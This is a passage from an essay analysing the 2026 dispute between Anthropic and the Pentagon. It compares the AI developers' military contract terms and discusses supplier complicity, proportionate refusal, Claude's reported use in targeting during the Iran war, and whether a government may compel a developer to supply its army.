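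Microsoft had the contract terms and the power to cut off service, but it had not detected the breach itself. In May it said it had found no evidence that anyone was using its technology to harm people in Gaza. Because Microsoft promises customers privacy, investigators in the later review relied on the company's own business records and did not look at what the unit had stored. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data elsewhere within days of the first story, before Microsoft cut off service.

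The withdrawal still ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance and showed other customers that the company would sometimes enforce its terms. But enforcement depended on sources who talked to journalists, and a supplier to a classified military network can't count on such sources.

### What the AI developers' contracts allow

Reporters have obtained more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). All four companies were doing more than selling the Pentagon a finished product. They agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting," and their agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information.

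The disputed terms came later. Anthropic kept two flat prohibitions in its contract but could not enforce them on a model it had delivered. OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes language under which the military may use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes" but won't use it to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control."

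That condition removes most of the restriction, because the Pentagon's directive bans no weapon and the Pentagon decides what its own policy requires. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so relaxing the directive later would not relax the contract. But in the published language, the directive's date appears in a sentence about testing, and the phrase about human control has no date.

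OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It delivers the model only through the cloud, runs its own safeguards and classifiers, and has engineers with security clearances working with the government. It says this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the device itself. The argument is good when applied to a drone flying through radio jamming, which can't reach the cloud, but weaker when applied to a missile battery with a reliable connection.

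The Pentagon apparently wanted these safeguards to interfere less. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document calling for models with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the language. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The corresponding passage in the contract signed on February 27 is fully redacted, so outsiders can't check whether the language was kept.

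Google agreed to looser terms in April. Under its contract, the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. The contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) notes that OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards, whereas Google agreed to adjust its own at the government's request.

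Less is known about xAI. It agreed in February to let the military use Grok on classified systems, and Fortune (2026) reports that xAI's terms resemble Google's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted to his staff that xAI would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want," but a competitor's prediction is weak evidence of xAI's actual terms. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full terms of the deals the Pentagon had announced with eight companies in May. She also asked whether the Pentagon had given any of those companies contract language it had refused Anthropic.

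| Developer | Term on autonomous weapons | Control after delivery | Source of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (until 2026) | Flat prohibition | None, apart from the model's training | Court rulings |
| OpenAI | Prohibition where law or policy requires human control | Cloud safeguards, classifiers, cleared staff | Excerpts OpenAI published |
| Google | "Should not be used" without appropriate oversight | Adjusts safeguards at the government's request | Press reports |
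| xAI | Unknown, within "any lawful purpose" | Unknown | Press reports |

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's had. This is true of the technical safeguards, if they work as described, but Anthropic's contract prohibited more uses.

### Cars and tanks

Anthropic restricted what the military could do with its product. Andrew Bowne found that other firms care more about what they themselves build. His doctoral study, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), examined why AI companies do or don't work with the Pentagon. He invited 370 American firms whose products might have a military use to take a survey, and 111 completed it. He then chose 15 participants with varied experience to interview.

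None of the 15 interviewees called ethics an absolute deal-breaker. Several from start-ups said their firms would not be comfortable supplying technology for lethal use even under human control, but most said theirs would. One interviewee from a large firm said it would "probably draw the line" at building something with "a uniquely military capability." Selling the Pentagon cars was fine, but tanks were "probably a different thing." The firm would happily sell translation, computer vision and rugged computers, and would leave it to the customer whether to train a vision model and fly it on a drone ("that's up to you").

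This interviewee would refuse to make the targeting system but would agree to the open sale. Anthropic, by contrast, wouldn't let the customer use its general-purpose model in autonomous weapons, even if the customer did all the work of adapting it.

The study can't show how common either view is. The sample was not random, as Bowne says, and a firm that dislikes military work is less likely to answer a survey about selling to the military. He was also serving in the armed forces, and people may tell an officer less about their moral doubts. The interviews also took place before language models became a major military product. But they show that at least one large supplier found the line between cars and tanks natural.

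Google seems to distinguish roughly between building autonomous weapons and supplying general-purpose technology. In February it left a Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Two months later it agreed to supply its general model for classified work.

### One model for the warehouse and the weapon

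An army can use an ordinary car, but turning it into a tank takes a factory. A language model can be used for both logistics and targeting without being rebuilt. An officer can ask the same model to route fuel trucks, then to rank a list of enemy positions, then to write software that recognizes vehicles in drone footage. A farmer who wants to count his tractors might make that last request too.

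A developer should therefore spell out what its restriction covers. Suppose Claude writes the vision software and the army installs it on a drone that attacks without an operator. Claude isn't on the drone, so the army could say it hasn't used Claude in a fully autonomous weapon. Amodei objected to using Claude to power such weapons, while Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes Anthropic's red line as covering the development of such weapons. OpenAI's cloud-only rule has the same gap, because code written in the cloud can run anywhere. A developer that objects to the weapon itself should forbid using its model to build or operate one. A developer that objects only to an unreliable model making the final choice could allow help with the code, provided somebody tests the result.

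Even a well-drafted restriction is hard to check, because whether a person approves each target usually depends on what happens outside the model. A classifier can detect a request to rank forty positions, but not whether an officer studied the list for an hour or a computer passed it straight to the drones. Cleared engineers might find out, if the army gives them access to the place where targets are approved. An unnamed source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) said that "the whole game" was building safe infrastructure and keeping oversight afterwards.

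So the line between general supply and one forbidden use is less clear for AI than for anesthetics, but an explicit prohibition still has some value. It gives officers a reason to hesitate and lets a whistleblower point to a broken promise. It also works fairly well in the most obvious case, where the army wants to mount the developer's model on a weapon and needs the developer's help to do it.

### The fear of interruption

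A restriction that can block a forbidden use in real time can also interrupt an operation already under way. Tillipman quotes a January memorandum in which Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." She reads this as covering built-in safeguards as well as contract terms. She asks which prevails if OpenAI's safeguards block something that the "all lawful uses" clause permits, a question the published terms don't settle.

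Tillipman suggests that the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it eliminates the risk that the supplier will disable the system mid-operation. It is hard to see how it does, since OpenAI has live control of its model and Anthropic had none. If the Pentagon mainly feared interruption, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's. Perhaps it trusted OpenAI not to use that control, or cared more about who interprets the limits.

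The government's lawyers had a better argument about the future. At the May hearing they warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines," and Judge Katsas said the military would soon need a different model from the one it was using. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he made the same point in his September opinion, writing that Anthropic could shape each new version through training and that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber."

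A supplier can reduce much of this fear through the contract. It can fix the list of forbidden uses for the whole term, let the army test each new version before switching, and promise never to cut off service during an operation. If the army breaks the terms, the supplier can refuse to renew. A supplier that promises not to cut off service gives up the chance to stop the first violation, which is a real loss if the violation is a massacre. But Anthropic never had that chance because it couldn't see its model in use, so it would have lost little by making the promise.

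### Does control make a supplier more responsible?

Claude has reportedly proposed targets in the Iran war, a use that Anthropic allowed. One might think that forbidding two other uses made Anthropic more responsible for all the rest, because it had considered what the military might do and had not forbidden proposing targets.

A supplier that forbids some uses of its product is no more to blame for the uses it allows than a rival that forbids nothing. The rival could have written exceptions too, but it allowed target lists along with everything else and chose not to think about them. Forbidding some uses does make it harder for a supplier to claim that nobody considered the others.

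Live control is different because the supplier must keep deciding whether to let the buyer continue, rather than deciding once whether to sell. A bartender who pours a drunk man his sixth whisky bears more responsibility than a shop that sold him the bottle. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, monitoring adds to what the supplier knows. The restricted sale scored 0.5 earlier, partly because the firm could only guess whether the army would keep its promise. If monitoring shows that the army has broken its promise and the firm does nothing, the firm's responsibility might rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Its score would then also rise to 0.9, even if it contributes no more than before.

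This gives a firm that wants to look innocent a reason to deliver the model and keep no logs. But giving up control to look innocent is no better than telling the sales staff never to ask what the army does.

A firm may also give up control for a decent reason, such as the army's need for a system that nobody outside can switch off. It then has to be more careful before the sale, because it can't intervene afterwards. If the army lies to such a firm about what it wants the model for, most of the blame moves to the army, as it moved to Arkansas if McKesson's account is right. This doesn't hold if the firm had good reason to expect the lie.

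OpenAI has taken on the greater responsibility. It says that its classifiers and cleared staff let it verify that the military respects its limits. If that is true, OpenAI could notice if the military started sending the model's target lists to drones without anyone reading them first, and it would share the blame if it noticed and kept the service running.

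## How much refusal is proportionate?

A supplier that catches an army breaking its promise could cut off the misused service, stop selling to the army or leave the country. The broader refusals make the supplier less complicit, but they also burden more innocent people. A proportionate restraint is a refusal no broader or more burdensome than its moral aim justifies. Judges have long applied a similar standard to governments, and with some changes it works for suppliers.

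### Four questions from constitutional law

When a government limits a right, judges in many countries ask whether the limit is proportionate. Lord Reed set out a version with four parts in a 2013 British case, drawing on a Canadian judgment from 1986, as UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) explains. Adapted to a supplier, the questions are:

1. Does the refusal have a legitimate aim, important enough to justify a cost to other people?
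2. Does refusing serve that aim?
3. Would a narrower refusal serve it about as well?
4. Do the benefits of refusing outweigh the harm to others?

Staying out of wrongful killing is a legitimate aim if the firm has reason to fear such killing. Emil Michael thought Anthropic had too little reason, and told CBS News that at some level "you have to trust your military" (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits a clear sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The rejection is weaker evidence than that, since officials may reject a vendor's limits simply because a vendor set them. But the Pentagon's power to rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons is enough to make the fear reasonable.

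A measure can fail to serve its aim. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy gives the example of a German law that made people who wanted only a falconry license pass a shooting exam (Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*). The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down because the exam did nothing for the proper practice of falconry. A firm that withheld payroll software to stop drones from choosing targets would make the same mistake. But if the firm only wants to avoid taking part, refusing to build the targeting system serves that aim even if a rival builds it the next day.

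Alexy's example of an unnecessarily broad measure is a ban on puffed-rice sweets, often shaped like Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses. The government feared that shoppers would mistake them for chocolate, and the court held that a label would have protected shoppers just as well. But the American judge Harry Blackmun warned that any judge with some imagination can think of something "a little less drastic" in almost any case. Lord Reed therefore counts only alternatives that would work "without unacceptably compromising" the aim, and critics should give a supplier the same leeway when they judge its refusal.

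For the final weighing, Alexy offers a formula. Leaving out a factor for how important each principle is in general, and putting it in terms of a refusal, it becomes:

> Weight = (harm of refusing × certainty of the harm) ÷ (good of refusing × certainty of the good)

The weight of a refusal is the harm it does divided by the good it does, with each multiplied by its probability. Harms and goods can count as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and a refusal is disproportionate if its weight is above 1. Suppose that denying an army one use of a language model has an even chance of doing light harm and an even chance of preventing a serious wrong. The weight is (1 × 0.5) ÷ (4 × 0.5), or 0.25, so the firm may refuse. If withholding a vaccine is certain to do serious harm and has a one-in-four chance of preventing an equally serious wrong, the weight is (4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 0.25), or 4, so the refusal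 is disproportionate. Alexy stresses that each number stands for a claim that somebody has to defend, so the formula can organize an argument without replacing it.

Alexy says that a legislature may decide either way when the weight is exactly 1. A firm should have at least as much freedom. Unlike a government that limits a right, a firm that declines a sale usually doesn't take away anything people were entitled to. Nobody expects a baker who closes on Sundays, for example, to prove that shorter hours would not have been enough. The questions should apply to a firm most strictly when people have a claim to its product, as they do under the duty of rescue.

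### Proportionality in attack

The laws of war use the word "proportionality" for a different rule. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) quotes the customary rule that an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated." A commander applying this rule weighs civilian deaths, injuries and property damage against what the attack is expected to gain, without counting the enemy soldiers he expects to kill.

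A supplier judging its own refusal has to count the effect on soldiers too, since they may be the ones who go without the product. The two standards can also give different answers about the same weapon. If an autonomous drone destroyed a missile launcher without hurting any civilians, it would satisfy the rule on attacks, but a firm that accepts the dignity argument could still be right to refuse to build it.

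### A ladder of refusals

Suppose a firm objects only to fully autonomous weapons. Suppose also that the army otherwise fights a just war decently and could replace most of the firm's products, but not quickly.

| Refusal | Result | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| One use: fully autonomous weapons | Passes | Only such a weapon could save a city, or machines come to spare more civilians than soldiers do |
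| All weapons work | Fails, because a narrower refusal would do | The firm objects to all killing, or cannot keep the forbidden use separate |
| All military sales | Fails, because most of the products have little to do with the weapons | The war itself is unjust |
| All sales in a country | Fails, because civilians lose too much | Nearly every customer helps the state do wrong |
| A life-saving good | Fails, because people die | The good is part of an attack, like anthrax vaccine for an army that plans to spread anthrax |

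Even the narrowest refusal needs careful wording. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supported Anthropic's lawsuit but told the company that its red lines needed refinement and asked what it meant by "lethal autonomous warfare." Without knowing whether that phrase covers a ship's missile defenses, we can't judge whether a narrower exclusion would have been enough.

A firm that refuses all weapons work could say that it has no practical way to separate autonomous weapons from other weapons, because a software change might make an operator-controlled drone autonomous. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument from the Pentagon. According to Bot Mutiny, the court said that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every contractor's use of Claude. If a defense department may drop a supplier to avoid a difficult inquiry, a small firm can fairly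 claim the same freedom to drop a type of work, though convenience is a poor reason to deny a city its air defenses.

A firm that ends all military sales loses whatever influence it had over the buyer. The UN Guiding Principles would have it use that influence first. Their commentary adds that the more severe the abuse, the sooner the firm needs to see change if it is to keep selling. A firm that learns one strike list was sent to drones without anyone reading it might reasonably demand an explanation before ending sales. If it learns that the army is massacring villagers, it should not spend a year in talks before acting.

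Anthropic's refusal to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party was far broader than its refusal to the Pentagon. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut these firms off. Only some of them were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Anthropic also had a broader aim, to preserve America's lead in AI, which a refusal limited to weapons would not have achieved. Whether it needed to cut off the firms that weren't on the list depends on how many of them would have passed the benefits on to the Chinese state.

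A firm that cuts off one country may also have to explain why it still sells to others. In 2009 the British Treasury ordered financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear program. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), five of nine UK Supreme Court judges found the order disproportionate because comparable banks posed the same risk, which made singling out one arbitrary. The other four thought the Treasury had good reasons for leaving other Iranian banks alone. The minority's view seems better for private firms, which may not be able to afford to drop every bad customer at once.

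How a firm withdraws also affects how much harm its refusal causes. The Ethical Trading Initiative defines responsible disengagement as a partial or full withdrawal in which the firm identifies, prevents and mitigates the effects on people's rights. For example, a software company leaving a country might keep hospital systems running until the hospitals find a replacement.

### Is Anthropic's line too narrow?

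The American air campaign against Iran began on February 28, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and the military used it anyway. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes what Claude added to the Maven targeting system. Commanders could ask for a type of target, such as radar stations or senior officers, and get a list ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Central Command also used Claude to assess intelligence and simulate battles, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

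Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Officers supposedly reviewed every target, so neither of Anthropic's exceptions applied.

Critics doubt that such reviews achieve much. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, so twenty officers working around the clock would have had less than half an hour for each. This doesn't prove they rushed, because planners may have vetted many of the opening targets long before the war. The lists the system rewrote during the fighting are more worrying, since nobody could have studied those in advance. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, feared that approval could become "a mere formality" because people tend to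 rely on the machine's output.

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps had not been updated to show it had long since become a school. Officials blamed human error and thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. More time for review would not help an officer who checks a target against an outdated map. Forbidding AI to suggest targets would not have corrected the map either, and a model with recent satellite images might have detected the playground.

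Anthropic's best reply is that human approval leaves somebody who can refuse to strike and answer for any strike that goes ahead. A ban on all help with targeting would also prevent the army from using a model to look for schools to avoid. However, Amodei's reason for his exception seems to apply more widely. If Claude is too unreliable to choose a target, it may also be too unreliable to write a target list that a tired officer will approve. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post written from OpenAI's side, calls helping people select targets "a very heavy burden" that needs very extensive testing first.

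As a middle option, Anthropic could have allowed target lists on condition that a person checked each target against evidence that did not come from the model. This would have been hard to enforce, but so were the exceptions it did insist on. Whether the condition is necessary is largely a question of fact. An army could test it by slipping false targets into practice lists and counting how many its officers catch. The results would not satisfy someone who thinks a person must consider each death even when this saves nobody, because that view rests on values.

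Other critics object that Anthropic's surveillance exception covers only Americans. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Irion argues in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans* that limits that protect only Americans make the rest of the world a legitimate target. According to an expert comment published by the University of Oxford (2026), the company's position may fall short of international human rights standards, which cover foreign surveillance too.

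Anthropic could reply that a government has the most power over its own citizens, and that if it spies on its opponents at home, it can keep them from ever voting it out. This is a good reason to consider domestic surveillance worse, but not a reason to permit foreign surveillance, because a government can also bomb the foreigners it watches or give their names to a friendly regime that will jail them. The exception is about right if the aim is to protect American democracy, but much too narrow if the aim is to protect people's privacy, because it leaves out foreigners.

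The remaining complaint is that Anthropic excluded a method of fighting when it should have objected to particular wars. The military reportedly used Claude in the January raid on Venezuela, which involved bombing across Caracas. Venezuela's defense ministry said the raid killed 83 people, according to a Guardian summary carried by AInauten's *US military used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Venezuela raid, report says*. Claude could have done anything from translating intercepted calls to planning the bombing, so it is hard to say how much it contributed. But anyone who thinks the raid or the Iran war was unjust will find it strange to worry about drones without operators while helping with either.

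Amodei answers that Anthropic has never objected to particular operations. This policy is sensible because a company that judged each war would have to do so quickly and without classified intelligence, and its customer could never rely on it. If the company instead refuses a whole category of weapons, the army can plan ahead. But this is mainly a reason not to cut off service during a war. A firm that comes to believe its customer starts unjust wars can still decline to renew the contract.

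Anthropic did the reverse. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, published on March 5 during the bombing of Iran, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost so that troops would not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations." This was a considerate way to leave if the war was just, but if it was unjust, Anthropic was offering to help with an unjust war. Whether the war was just depends on the factual question of what threat Iran posed and the moral question of how grave a threat must be to justify going to war.

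### Could soldiers die for want of the tool?

The Pentagon complained that Anthropic refused too much. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, told Fortune (2026) in February that partners must be "willing to help our warfighters win in any fight," and that the issue was ultimately the safety of troops and the American people. The Iran war shows why officials might think so. Someone Fortune (2026) interviewed after the first strikes thought they would have been almost impossible to carry out that way without AI. If AI makes an army fast enough to destroy missile launchers before they fire, an army without it will lose people.

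But Anthropic's exceptions did not prevent any use of Claude in which people approved the targets. The soldiers' own department says it does not want weapons that attack without that approval, so soldiers can hardly be dying for lack of them. Anthropic had also agreed in December 2025 to let the military use its models for missile and cyber defense, according to *Selective Virtue* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay very critical of the company. Refusing to help with missile defense would be the refusal most likely to get people killed.

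The objection is more serious when it is about the next war. An enemy might jam every radio link, so that only drones that need no operator would still work. Suppose that each month such drones would save twenty soldiers but kill five soldiers and thirty civilians by mistake. Refusing to supply them would then save lives overall, but if engineers cut the mistakes by nine tenths, more people would die if the drones were refused than if they were supplied.

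Most of this dispute is therefore about facts, such as how often the drones make mistakes and how well the alternatives work. The rest is about values, specifically how much weight to give each person's death. A commander who gave each of his own soldiers three times the weight of a foreign civilian would want the drones even before the engineers improved them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly put "America's warfighters and civilians at risk," which leaves it unclear how much weight he would give non-American civilians.

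### Is the line incoherent?

*Selective Virtue* is by Scott Rutter, a retired lieutenant colonel who commanded an infantry task force in the Iraq war. He considers Anthropic's concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance legitimate but denies that the company has the standing to press them. His argument is roughly this:

1. Amodei predicts that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.
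2. Anthropic builds and sells this technology as fast as it can.
3. A company that knowingly does so much harm to civilians cannot claim moral authority over what the military does with its product.

Even if Anthropic is a hypocrite, its limits may be right. A shopkeeper who smokes should still refuse to sell cigarettes to children. The two decisions also differ on the four questions. Refusing to sell AI to employers would sacrifice enormous benefits, since Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment also includes a cure for cancer and an economy growing by 10 percent a year. Refusing one military use would sacrifice far less. Governments can also support people who lose their jobs, but they can't compensate people who are killed.

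Rutter makes a better point when he allows that building AI at full speed may be the only rational choice in such a competitive market. If Anthropic defends itself that way, it is arguing that someone else would do it anyway, which is the excuse it declined to use about weapons. It could answer that staying in the market gives it more influence over how AI affects jobs, but it would need to show some results.

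He also finds it incoherent to support a campaign that struck more than 1,700 targets in 72 hours and then balk at autonomous targeting, which he calls "risk management dressed as moral philosophy." "Risk management" is an accurate description of the weapons exception, since Amodei's main reason was that the product was not ready. But that reason is consistent with supporting the campaign, just as a company can consistently sell an army trucks for a war while refusing to sell it one with bad brakes.

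Two things Amodei wrote a month apart are harder to reconcile. In a January essay he drew absolute lines against domestic mass surveillance and propaganda but treated autonomous weapons as more complicated. His main concern about these weapons was that too few people would have their "fingers on the button," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The research he offered in February to make such weapons more reliable could increase that risk. He can hold both views if he insists on political safeguards as well as accuracy, such as a rule that several officials must authorize each deployment. But then he would have to keep refusing even a perfectly accurate weapon until a government adopted such a rule.

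The Catholic Church has a simpler position. National Catholic Register's *Anthropic's Break With the Pentagon Ignites AI Ethics Debate* quotes Pope Francis's 2024 statement that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." For now, the Church's position and Amodei's both rule out putting Claude in a fully autonomous weapon. The two positions will conflict if the machines become reliable enough for Amodei, and we could not then settle which is right by testing the machines' accuracy.

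## May a government compel a developer to supply?

Even if a developer has good reasons to refuse, a government may still be entitled to compel it to supply the army. Governments already draft soldiers, take land for roads and collect taxes from pacifists. In February Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president order companies to accept defense contracts.

An army that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, punish the supplier or force it to sell. Several of Anthropic's critics gave good reasons for buying elsewhere but used them to justify punishing the company or forcing it to sell.

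### Luckey on elected leaders and executives

Palmer Luckey, who founded the drone maker Anduril, made the best-known case for the Pentagon in a post on X, which Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes. He asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. In his view, even limits that sound simple give executives decisions that belong to the voters' representatives. If a contract allows autonomous systems only for defense, someone has to decide whether defense includes protecting a ship during an attack, or a carrier stationed off the coast of a country that feels threatened by it.

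Luckey also made a practical complaint in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). He argued that if every supplier sets its own limits, planners will have to check each operation against five companies' limits.

These are good reasons for an army to prefer a supplier that sets no limits. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, accepts that they might justify ending the contract, though he adds that a far-sighted defense secretary might welcome limits that would bind a less scrupulous successor. But he thinks Luckey conflates two claims: that the public should choose the leaders who decide how to defend the country, and that everyone must supply their labor and products for any purpose the government demands. Democracy requires only the first. An elected mayor may decide to build a stadium, but she can't force a particular architect to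 design it.

Luckey's principle is also too broad. Angelo (2026) reports in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* that Luckey said anyone who wants defense companies to go beyond the law in choosing whom they work with wants a "corporatocracy." Anthropic went beyond the law in this way when it cut off Chinese-linked firms that were not on the Pentagon's list, and it is hard to see how this took any power from American voters.

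Luckey's post called Anthropic's position one that the United States "cannot possibly accept." But he also told Axios that somebody could probably have obtained "something equivalent to those policies" by raising the matter more tactfully. If so, the policies themselves were not a threat to democracy.

The principle that elected representatives should decide also binds Hegseth, who may act against a supplier only with powers Congress has given him. The Daily Economy's *Anthropic vs. The Pentagon* notes that during the Korean War the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of steel mills, which Congress had not authorized.

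### What the public thinks

Wiblin also answers Luckey with a poll. From March 6 to 9, the Economist and YouGov asked Americans whether AI companies should be able to restrict the military's use of their tools or the military should be able to use them any way it wants. YouGov (2026) reports that 44% sided with the companies and 25% with the military, while nearly a third chose neither. Democrats favored the companies by 64% to 10%, and Republicans favored the military by 47% to 24%.

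Morning Consult found a similar gap when it surveyed 1,976 adults online on February 25, with a margin of error of two points. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 53% would let companies restrict uses such as autonomous weapons, while 29% would require them to give the military full access. Opinion was closer on using emergency laws to make AI companies comply, with 45% opposed and 35% in favor. Republicans favored it by 54% to 29%. More than half of the sample had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so many of these answers were probably first reactions.

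Poll results also depend on the options offered. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* included a compromise between the company and the military, which 23% of voters chose. Another 42% said the company should decide, and 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology regardless.

The polls make it hard to claim that Anthropic defied the public, but they don't show that it had a right to refuse. An elected government may make unpopular decisions, and a right to refuse would give a developer little protection if it lapsed whenever public opinion changed.

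A larger survey tested whether people who reject autonomous weapons also reject military AI in general. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling firm Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan and five European Union countries. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated six military uses of AI, from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated their agreement with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

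The researchers preregistered the prediction that people who agreed more strongly with these statements would support military AI less. But across the six uses taken together, each extra point of agreement went with a change of −0.01 in support, which is indistinguishable from zero. Each extra point of belief in AI's benefits to society went with 0.45 more support.

The fully autonomous weapon was still the least popular use in every country. In a follow-up analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, people who objected to lethal autonomy did give this weapon lower ratings. But its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The question described a defensive system, and an offensive one might have done worse.)

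Anthropic is willing to supply nearly everything except this one kind of weapon, so its position resembles a distinction that many people draw. The survey had no question about whether a company may insist on that distinction when a government disagrees.

### Thompson on power

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, likes Luckey's argument but offers one that he calls "much more basic and brutal":

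1. Amodei has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
2. If AI is that powerful, or becomes so, a company that builds it is building a power base that could rival the US military.
3. The United States cannot tolerate a power inside its borders that insists on independence from its control.
4. Anthropic must therefore leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government will either destroy the company or remove Amodei.

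Thompson says he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed. But he thinks that might makes right in international law and that Anthropic has to align itself with the same reality at home.

Wiblin replies that Thompson goes from predicting what powerful people will do to telling us to accept it. A shopkeeper who won't pay protection money can expect a broken window, but the gang still has no right to break it. Wiblin also doubts that the government was acting on Thompson's worry about a private rival to the military. Officials with that worry would presumably have dealt with the whole industry, guarded against leaks to China and asked Congress for new laws. Instead they punished one company over its contract and signed looser contracts with its competitors.

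I think the main difficulty with compelling a developer to supply the army is that it would not reduce the danger of a private company controlling a powerful technology. Most people would not let a private company own nuclear weapons, and if AI becomes comparably dangerous, the state should have a say in who builds it and how. But forcing a company that owned a warhead to sell another one to the army would leave the first in private hands. Similarly, making Anthropic accept an "all lawful uses" clause would have increased the Pentagon's power without reducing Anthropic's.

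Thompson's premise is a better argument for regulating every leading developer. Wiblin has wanted more such oversight for years, and critics such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused people like him of hypocrisy for opposing the Pentagon. Wiblin replies that one can support a fire chief's power to close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes.

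### Ending a contract and punishing a refusal

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, makes a narrower claim. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer said after the August ruling that a company may criticize the government and "decline its business." But Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company cannot reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." The institute had told the D.C. Circuit that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology can create a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

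Dependence does create obligations. A supplier that waited until an army relied on it and then added conditions would be exploiting that reliance. But Anthropic's two limits were in its terms from the start, and it was the Pentagon that asked to change them. Thayer also concedes that a firm may decline the government's business. If a firm may refuse to sell at all, it may presumably offer to sell on terms that the buyer is free to reject.

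Before the deadline, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* that the Pentagon should cancel the contract, pay the normal damages and connect OpenAI's or Google's models to its classified systems, or use Grok if those companies refused too. An army can reasonably want to avoid restrictions, he said, but then it shouldn't sign contracts that impose them. He found it unreasonable to sign such a contract, demand changes, and threaten to destroy the company when it declined.

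A buyer that ends a contract deprives the seller of future sales to which it had no right, but a buyer that also tells the seller's other customers to stay away leaves the seller worse off than if the two had never done business. The Pentagon was acting as a customer when it stopped using Claude, and arguably also when it kept contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Hegseth's announcement that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic went much further than a customer's choice.

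Punishing developers for refusing one use of their technology can also lead them to refuse the government as a customer altogether. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* predicted that AI companies with any scruples would learn to avoid defense work.

### What the Defense Production Act can order

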